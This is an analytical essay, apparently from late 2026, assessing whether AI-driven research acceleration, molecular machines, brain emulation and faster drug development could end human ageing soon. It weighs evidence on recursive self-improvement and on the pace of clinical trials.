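*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that Claude found in nature. Anthropic announced the discovery in September, along with a new biology laboratory, and linked the project to Amodei's argument about speeding up discoveries. Its scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. They examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20, according to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026).

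One copy noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an enzyme in a giant virus that infects bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describe repeats about 200 DNA letters long, next to a second gene that seems to work with the enzyme. They then showed that the repeats produce a set of separate RNA molecules during infection. CRISPR has a similar layout and uses its RNAs to find targets. Nobody yet knows what the new system does, or whether it can edit genes.

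Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said it was essentially his own unpublished finding. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he first identified the enzymes in 2022 and that his group found the RNAs more than a year before the announcement. It also reports that he had given Claude drafts of his thesis and a paper about them. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to those conversations, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

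Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying. In an email quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that people guided the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas, also points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

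For a forecast of faster science, how Claude found the pattern matters more than who deserves the credit. If Mestre's drafts reached the model through its training, the search is very little evidence of useful judgement. If they didn't, it is good evidence, even though Claude wasn't first, because Claude independently found in under a day something that a specialist group had thought worth years of study. If people heavily guided the search, the strength of the evidence would be somewhere in between.

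Both results are a long way from a treatment for human ageing. OpenAI's designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, but a drug can hit its target and still harm patients, as torcetrapib did. None of the five targets was chosen to test a treatment for ageing, and nobody has yet shown which targets would slow it in people. The enzyme system is at an even earlier stage. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, used them to build an editing tool in 2012, and got the first medicine based on it approved in 2023. Anthropic estimates that a search like Claude's would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If the enzyme system took as long as CRISPR to produce a medicine, saving three months at the start would shorten those 36 years by less than 1%.

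Amodei could reply that AI will also speed up the later steps, but that depends partly on robots. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told Scripps News that laboratory robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

### Making old cells young

Cell reprogramming is the most direct of the biological approaches to ageing. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four proteins can turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. The process removes many signs of age, but it also removes the cell's identity, so a heart cell would stop being a heart cell, and stem cells in the wrong place can grow into tumours. Researchers therefore try partial reprogramming, switching the proteins on only briefly or leaving one out, hoping to make a cell younger without changing its type.

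Partial cellular reprogramming has worked to some extent in mice. In 2016 a team at the Salk Institute lengthened the lives of mice with a premature-ageing disease by about 30%. In 2024 Rejuvenate Bio reported giving genes for three of the reprogramming proteins to normal mice aged 124 weeks, near the end of their lives. Treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with 8.9 for untreated mice. The treatment roughly doubled their remaining life but lengthened their whole lives by only about 7%. In January 2026 US regulators cleared a first human trial, run by Life Biosciences, for diseases of the optic nerve.

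AI has already improved Yamanaka's proteins. The originals are inefficient. They usually convert fewer than 0.1% of treated cells, and the process can take three weeks. Retro Biosciences used GPT-4b micro, a small OpenAI model trained largely on protein sequences, to redesign two of them. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), more than 30% of the model's versions of the protein SOX2 outperformed the natural one, although on average they differed from it in more than 100 of 317 amino acids. Earlier screens typically had success rates below 10%. The best combinations raised markers of reprogramming more than 50-fold in human cells, and the result held up in cells from several donors.

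The 50-fold figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline was near zero. On the tenth day the scientists could detect no late-stage markers in cells that had the natural proteins, so almost any success would produce a large ratio. The markers also measure how completely a cell turns into a stem cell, and a treatment for a living person has to avoid that complete change.

In a second test, more relevant to ageing, the scientists damaged the DNA of skin cells with a cancer drug. Cells with the new proteins ended up with less damage than cells with the original proteins. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and sudden damage from a drug only roughly resembles decades of wear. OpenAI describes no tests in animals.

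### Molecular machines

Some writers expect a superintelligence to build machines that repair the body molecule by molecule. The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Cells already contain molecular machines that copy DNA, cut out damaged pieces and assemble proteins. Drexler argued that engineers could build more capable ones using "assemblers" that put each molecule where the design requires. Computer-guided repair machines could then enter cells and correct damage. On this argument, they would be able to treat every kind of ageing, because all damage consists of molecules in the wrong arrangement.

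Robert Freitas's best-known design, from 1998, is an artificial red blood cell made of 18 billion atoms, in the form of a diamond sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across. It would carry over 200 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. A single assembler placing one atom per second would need about 570 years to make one. Drexler's plan therefore requires huge numbers of fast assemblers, which would first have to build one another.

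The chemist Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that assemblers were impossible because the "fingers" needed to hold and guide every atom in a reaction would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered in a published exchange in 2003 that enzymes build molecules precisely without such fingers. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can't make materials like diamond. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the dispute in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such machines could do.

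Experimenters have managed some of the simplest steps. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put another back. In 2013 chemists in Manchester made a molecule that travels along a track and joins three amino acids in a set order. In 2018 researchers used folded DNA to carry a clotting agent to tumours in mice. Nobody has built an assembler or any of Freitas's devices.

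The LessWrong commenters who found Amodei too cautious rely heavily on this route, because fast molecular machines could remove the delays in ordinary experiments. But somebody would have to develop the first machines with ordinary experiments. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than people would, since it could do much more of the design by calculation, though any estimate of how many fewer is a guess.

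### Mind uploading

Uploading would leave the ageing body behind. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The robot scans a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that behaves the same way, and lets the patient switch between the two to check that nothing feels different. It then removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end, the skull is empty, the mind is running on a computer, and the body dies.

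Sandberg and Bostrom turned the idea into an engineering plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). A laboratory would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, and photograph them at a resolution of about five millionths of a millimetre. Software would trace every neuron and connection and estimate how each behaves. A computer would then run the model, with a simulated body and surroundings. Nobody would have to understand how the whole brain produces thought, because copying the parts accurately should be enough.

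They were unsure how much detail the copy would need. They estimated that if simple models of neurons are enough, a computer would have to do about 10¹⁸ operations per second, a speed supercomputers reached in 2022. A model that includes the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron would need about 10²², and one that also includes its chemistry about 10²⁵.

Brain mapping has advanced a long way since then. In 2024, scientists published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. The same year, a team from Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain. The imaging took nearly a year of microscope time, and the data filled 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole human brain has 86 billion neurons and a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

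People spent about 33 years of combined labour correcting the software's mistakes in the fly map. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would take 20 million years of labour. A million AI workers, each ten times as fast as a person, could do it in two years. But at the speed of the Harvard project, one microscope would take about a million years to scan the brain, so somebody would also have to build a great many microscopes or invent much faster ones.

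Turning a map into a working brain is harder still. Since 1986, biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but they still can't reproduce all its behaviour from it. A diagram shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much about how strongly they connect and all the chemical signals that travel outside the connections. In 2024 researchers used the fly's map to build a simple model that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, though this is well short of emulating a fly. *Machines of Loving Grace* calls uploading almost certainly possible in principle but probably out of reach in the first five to ten years of powerful AI.

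Even a perfect emulation might not save anybody's life. Suppose the scan leaves the patient unharmed. There is now a program with the patient's memories, but the patient will still grow old and die. It seems strange to say that the patient has moved into the computer. If they haven't, then destroying the brain during the scan can't move them there either.

Moravec answered that a person is a pattern, which survives if any copy of it does. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that questions of identity may have no deep answer, and that people should care about whether somebody continues their memories and character. Chalmers prefers gradual replacement, as in Moravec's operation. If replacing one neuron with a chip doesn't kill a person, and replacing the next doesn't either, it is hard to say at which neuron the person dies. Critics can reply that small steps sometimes add up to a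 large change even when no single step makes the difference.

In a large 2020 survey of philosophers, 54% thought that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would amount to death, and 27% thought the person would survive. No experiment could settle the question, because an emulation would report having survived either way. Official statistics would count anyone whose body was destroyed in uploading as dead, so forecasters who count uploaded people as survivors have to state that in advance.

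## Whether AI progress will run away

Amodei's compressed century requires AI that is better at research than Nobel Prize winners, and fast molecular machines would probably require something much better. I. J. Good thought that machines would reach that level quickly once they could design other machines, but he left out how hard each improvement is to find. Progress will speed up if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder, and slow down if the improvements get harder faster.

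### A model of returns

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of computers and AI does all its research. Let A be the efficiency of its software, measured by how many AI researchers of a given quality those computers can run. Let r, the returns to research, be the number of times A doubles whenever the total research ever done doubles. Total research then grows at a rate proportional to A, and A is proportional to total research raised to the power r, which gives

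A′ = g·A^(2 − 1/r)

where A′ is how fast A grows and g is a constant. This is Sandberg's growth equation with φ equal to 2 − 1/r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

| r | Fifth doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 512 years | 1,023 years |
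| 0.8 | 2 years | 4.8 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 7 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 3 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. Small differences in r near the threshold therefore matter a lot, and nobody has measured r precisely.

Most inventions that help researchers are far below the threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved Xerox's engineers some trips to the library, which slightly sped up the design of the next photocopier. This feedback loop died out almost at once.

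The model assumes that the laboratory never buys more computers, but real laboratories keep buying them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues and r is 0.5, the model implies that growth in software efficiency will also settle at 2.5-fold a year instead of fading. So AI could improve very quickly without running away, as long as people keep adding chips and electricity.

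### The case for a runaway

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI doing AI research has a roughly even chance of making progress accelerate. They rely on studies of several kinds of software, in which doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. That would put r above 1. They also see a lot of room for improvement, because training a model today takes very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in growing up.

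In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden model what would happen after AI had fully automated this research. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, but only about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. Even people who take a runaway seriously often expect a much smaller one than the curve at r = 2 shows.

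A second argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* doesn't depend on AI progress running away. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, measured as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model falls about tenfold while the computing power available grows 2.5-fold. AI still contributes less than people do, but at these growth rates it would soon overtake them.

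In the cautious scenario, AI matches humanity's total research effort just as training runs stop getting bigger, with no feedback loop. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for the next decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a 600-fold rise in total research effort over ten years would be enough for a century of technical progress, and this scenario gives a ten-million-fold one. The calculation treats thought as the only input to research, which is reasonable for mathematics but much less so for medicine.

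### The case against

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that supporters have not justified forecasts of growth on this scale. One model in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has machine intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaching infinity at 18. Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary and asks for equally strong evidence. He is right about that model, but ending ageing might take much less than a thousandfold increase in intelligence, so the forecast of immortality through superintelligence could hold without such growth.

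Thorstad's main objection is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because the industry's research effort grew 18-fold. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the problems themselves become harder.

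Supporters can use the same figures. Chip density doubled more than 21 times in those years while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. In the model above, r would be about 5. Ideas for improving chips got much harder to find, but chips improved far faster than the difficulty grew. If chips had been doing the research, and the amount they did had grown in proportion to their density, progress would have run away.

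For the economy as a whole, Bloom's estimate, which MacAskill and Moorhouse use in their own calculations, implies a much lower r of about 0.3, so doubling research effort would raise productivity by only about 25%. Even if ideas get harder to find, then, AI progress might or might not run away, depending on whether AI research is more like chip research or research in general. The software studies put it between the two, not far from the threshold. These estimates are probably too high, because they attribute to researchers gains that came partly from spending more on equipment.

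Thorstad next objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than the things engineers improve. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the units. On the Elo scale for chess, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Supporters of the runaway forecast can also make their case without measuring intelligence, because software that costs half as much to run lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers. But extra researchers are a poor substitute for better ones. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat tens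 of thousands of chess players who analysed and voted on each move as a team. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this game to show how much an improvement in quality is worth. It also suggests that a laboratory might gain little from a million more copies of a mediocre researcher.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but doesn't speed up the rest, the whole process gets only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be experiments, because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and training takes computers and time. Supporters of the intelligence explosion idea reply that AI would design better experiments and learn more from each one. They can also accept the limit, since a tenfold speed-up would still change the world very quickly. The limit would rule out only the most extreme versions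 of the explosion.

Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer would always produce a proportionately better design, and pointed out that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. This is a good reply, because Turing's success is almost no evidence of whether returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement.

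In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves predicted that a "complexity brake" would slow progress towards human-level AI. They thought such AI would require a detailed scientific understanding of the human mind, and that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. Neuroscience has gone much as they expected. But AI researchers avoided this problem by training large networks on huge amounts of data, without first understanding how people think. The brake may still matter for research on ageing, because researchers have to work with the human body as it is.

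In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of runaway growth in economic statistics. He argued that growth could explode only if computing can easily substitute for ordinary labour and materials, in which case capital's share of income should rise and productivity growth should accelerate. Capital's share was rising slowly, but productivity growth was not accelerating, so he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data predate the current AI boom. His tests would also be slow to detect an explosion that began inside a few laboratories, because new technology takes years to affect national productivity.

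### The evidence in December 2026

AI has become extremely good at mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in her field, including a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came the same month. These results show that AI can produce ideas that the best human specialists had missed for decades. They came in a field where a computer can check the answer and no experiment is needed.

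AI already does much of the work of AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and takes part in more than 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided. Code is an input to research, so progress may not have increased by the same factor.

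A better measure is how fast the models improve. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On the company's index of test scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Its best guess was that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it was very uncertain about that figure.

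This is good evidence that the feedback loop exists, but not that r is above 1. A one-time gain from better tools would also double the pace, but the pace would then stop rising, whereas in a runaway it would keep rising even with a fixed supply of computers. One year of data can't distinguish the two. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

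The estimate of a doubling has weaknesses too. The index covers well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Zvi Mowshowitz treats the findings as a warning in his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but he accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump in 2026 with no other change of pace. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on models that the company has not released. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

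Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered this very weak evidence. People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. But if the staff are even roughly right, the difference between 12 times the productivity and twice the progress suggests that something other than their own work is limiting the company's progress.

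In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that recent progress has come mostly from better algorithms, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had assumed. This supports the idea that software can improve quickly without ever-larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If experiments need computers as much as ideas, doubling the number of AI researchers will less than double the useful research, and r will be lower than the software studies suggest.

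Public tests also show faster progress, though less clearly. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates of the longest programming tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person:

| Model | Released | Task length | Doubling time since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
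| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

A runaway would produce shrinking doubling times. But METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, and at 5 hours the last doubling time would be about eight months, which would mean the trend had slowed. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had little left to measure it with. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

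The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat that trend with a record 174. But when Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Those weaknesses matter a lot in research, which involves deciding what question to ask next.

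### Three outcomes that forecasters ran together

I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion as soon as a machine surpassed people at every intellectual task. Other forecasters of the 1960s also tended to treat machine intelligence as one event, but it now looks more like three.

AI passed human level in chess in the 1990s and in parts of research mathematics by late 2026, but it has not done so in every field. Epoch's employees still do their own jobs better than the best models, and robots are still much clumsier than people at laboratory work.

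A self-sustaining explosion has not happened either. AI has probably made AI research faster, but people still choose the directions and run the process. METR concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw signs this could change soon.

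The third outcome could come before the second, although Good put general superiority first. An explosion requires AI that is good at AI research, but such an AI could still be bad at law or plumbing when the explosion begins.

### Dates and odds

Informed people disagree widely about what comes next, and they also forecast different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
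| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Ege Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Not stated |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |

In November 2026, Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional estimate of 65%. This is the highest estimate, but it is for the easiest target, minimal AGI. Minimal AGI means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, which is far short of superintelligence.

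Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he defends his new forecast of 2030, the last year of Vinge's window. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is a fair reason to expect more from AI wherever computers can check the work, but Epoch's results suggest that it transfers less well to research with vaguer goals.

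Erdil and Kokotajlo debated the question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026). Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said they mainly disagreed about whether better AI could keep improving itself with a fixed pool of computers and roughly fixed data. He gave a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, such a loop would produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil also co-wrote the study of software returns that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite for an r above 1, so he knows that evidence well, but he still finds it too weak for high confidence.

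Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate a lot after that, and he expects weaknesses, such as models' need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes are mostly about how people see the history of technology, and only secondarily about technical facts. History does give reasons for caution. They cite the historian Henry Adams, who in 1909, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. But r is a fact about AI research, though nobody can yet measure it well. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds the existing evidence insufficient to forecast how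 automated AI research will develop, and recommends collecting better indicators from AI companies.

The next few years should help settle the question. If the explosion hasn't happened by 2029, a 55% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.30 and Erdil's 20% forecast will have 0.04. If it has, the scores will be 0.20 and 0.64. Useful evidence may come sooner. If AI takes over nearly all AI research in 2027 or 2028, and progress per unit of computing power then levels off, r is probably below 1. If the pace of progress keeps doubling while the supply of computers grows no faster than before, Erdil's estimate was probably too low.

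## Whether experiments and clinical trials set the pace

Runaway progress in AI research would happen in software, where researchers can test an idea by training a model for a few days or weeks. To test a treatment for ageing, they have to give it to animals or people and then wait.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine Wired, thinks that people who expect superintelligence to end death overlook how long experiments take. Kelly (2017) criticizes this as "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, and longer life is one of his main examples. He argues that a superintelligence could read every biology paper ever written and still not know how the body works, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Getting it takes a great many experiments, whose results contradict one another and call for further experiments. Most experiments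 on living things take days, months or years, because "the slow metabolism of a cell cannot be sped up". He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly argues against people who expect cures within a day or a year of superintelligence. He accepts that AI will make discovery significantly faster, and Amodei's forecast of a compressed century already allows for the time that experiments on cells and animals take. So Kelly and Amodei disagree about how many experiments must run one after another and how long each takes. If a treatment needs five successive year-long experiments on old mice and then ten years of human trials, a brilliant designer who could manage with only two of the mouse experiments would cut the total from 15 years to 12.

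Kelly doesn't estimate either quantity, and he goes too far when he says that no amount of thinking will reveal how cells age. Existing data can contain answers that nobody has noticed. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out. But that work had taken five decades, and biologists have no comparable collection of treatments that slow human ageing.

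### Ideas waiting for experiments

If Kelly is right, making thinking easier should produce a backlog of untested ideas. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists and found some evidence of one. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

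Checking the output also takes up some of the time saved. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein to check it. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says he expects clinical testing and repeated experiments to remain necessary even if models get very good.

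The scientists surveyed came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and they were judging their own work. A longer backlog of hypotheses might also contain worse ones, and Codreanu and colleagues didn't measure their quality. Only about a quarter of the scientists said physical experiments or data collection were their main constraint, so the survey doesn't show that laboratory work limits science in general.

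According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) models what would happen to research output if AI did all the non-physical work while budgets stayed the same. Output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and statistics, but only three- to fourfold in biology and chemistry, where physical tasks take up about 40% of researchers' time. At that pace, biology would make 30 or 40 years of progress in ten years, whereas Amodei expects at least 50.

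The model doesn't settle the question, because it leaves out much of what Amodei is counting on. It doesn't fully account for the quality of ideas, and it assumes that people, not robots, keep doing the physical work. It also leaves out some equipment and material costs, and including them would reduce the gain.

In *Science at the Frontier*, a study for OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study covered scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so few were likely to be sceptical, and "speed up" could mean anything from 10% faster to ten times faster.

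### From an idea to a medicine

A new drug goes through laboratory and animal tests and then three phases of human trials. The table combines typical durations from industry studies with success rates for 2014 to 2023 from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Average time | Share that go on | What AI can shorten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery and animal tests | 5–6 years | About a third | Most of the design work |
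| Phase I: safety, in dozens of people | 2.3 years | 47% | Planning and recruitment |
| Phase II: signs of benefit, in hundreds | 3.6 years | 28% | Planning, recruitment, choice of patients |
| Phase III: proof of benefit, often in thousands | 3.3 years | 55% | The same, but not the follow-up |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 years | 92% | Paperwork and analysis |

The last four percentages multiply to 6.7%, so about one drug in 15 that enters human trials reaches patients. Large companies seem to do better. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of about 14% for 18 of them between 2006 and 2022.

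Success also depends on the disease. Citeline, the Norstella business that collects the data, reports success rates of 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. It partly attributes the differences to how well researchers understand a disease and whether they have a proven way to measure improvement. Ageing does badly on both, so the first drugs for ageing will probably fail more often than average.

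Even if AI made discovery instantaneous, developing a treatment would still take about ten years. AI could shorten this further by finding volunteers faster and handling the paperwork, but it can't shorten a six-month follow-up period.

AI could do more by choosing better drugs to test. Doubling the share that pass Phase II, from 28% to 56%, would double the number of medicines from the same number of trials. Each successful medicine would still take as long as before, so AI might greatly increase the supply of new medicines without making the first one arrive much sooner.

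Ten-year trials wouldn't necessarily rule out longevity escape velocity. In de Grey's version, the first therapies give people about 30 extra years, which leaves time for two or three more rounds of trials. Ten-year trials are a much bigger problem for forecasts that put escape velocity in the early 2030s, because a drug that enters its first human trial in 2026 would typically reach patients around 2036.

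### Eroom's law

Drug research offers a historical test of whether better tools produce faster results. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold, halving about every nine years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards to contrast it with Moore's law and the rapid improvement of computer chips over the same period.

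The tools of drug research had improved quickly too. An essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* points out that DNA sequencing, automated chemical screening and computer-aided design all became widespread or far cheaper while new drugs became far more expensive. This is good evidence for Kelly's side, because generating and testing candidates much faster didn't make medicines cheaper to discover.

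The number of drugs approved each year didn't fall, but companies spent much more on each one, partly for reasons that had little to do with biology. When a patent expires, a good drug becomes a cheap generic, and any new drug for the same disease has to beat it. That pushes companies away from the diseases they know how to treat and towards harder ones, such as advanced Alzheimer's. Standards for protecting patients also rose, since doctors in the 1950s experimented on people in ways that would horrify doctors today.

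The OECD essay argues that the main scientific problem is that laboratory and animal models often fail to predict what a drug will do in people. Mice with bacterial infections were a good guide to antibiotics, but mice with artificial versions of Alzheimer's have been a poor guide to treating the disease. A model that ranks drug candidates correctly is more useful than the ability to test a hundred times as many. This could encourage supporters of the joined claim, since a clever scientist might invent a better model. But the scientist would still have to compare the model's predictions with results in patients to find out whether it is better.

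The hundredfold fall stopped around 2010. Annual approvals then roughly doubled, partly because genetics helped companies find drugs for rare diseases, though each of these drugs helps fewer people. Costs have kept rising, but more slowly. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025 for a group of the largest companies. After inflation, the cost rose by about 50%, a rate at which it would double every 25 years. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of 200 companies, gives a figure of over $3.5 billion per new drug and also finds that efficiency has recently stabilized.

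Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that companies started 32% fewer new drug projects over five years while research spending rose 45%. Companies may be running out of ideas, or they may be getting better at rejecting weak drugs early. Even so, Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* counts 22,940 drugs in development at the start of 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2001. If AI only adds more candidates, it will add to the part of the process that is already crowded.

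### How many deaths a trial needs

The most direct way to test an ageing treatment is to give it to half of a large group and count deaths. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many deaths they need:

D = 4·(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the death rate with the treatment divided by the death rate without it. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If a treatment cuts the death rate by 20%, HR is 0.8 and D is about 630.

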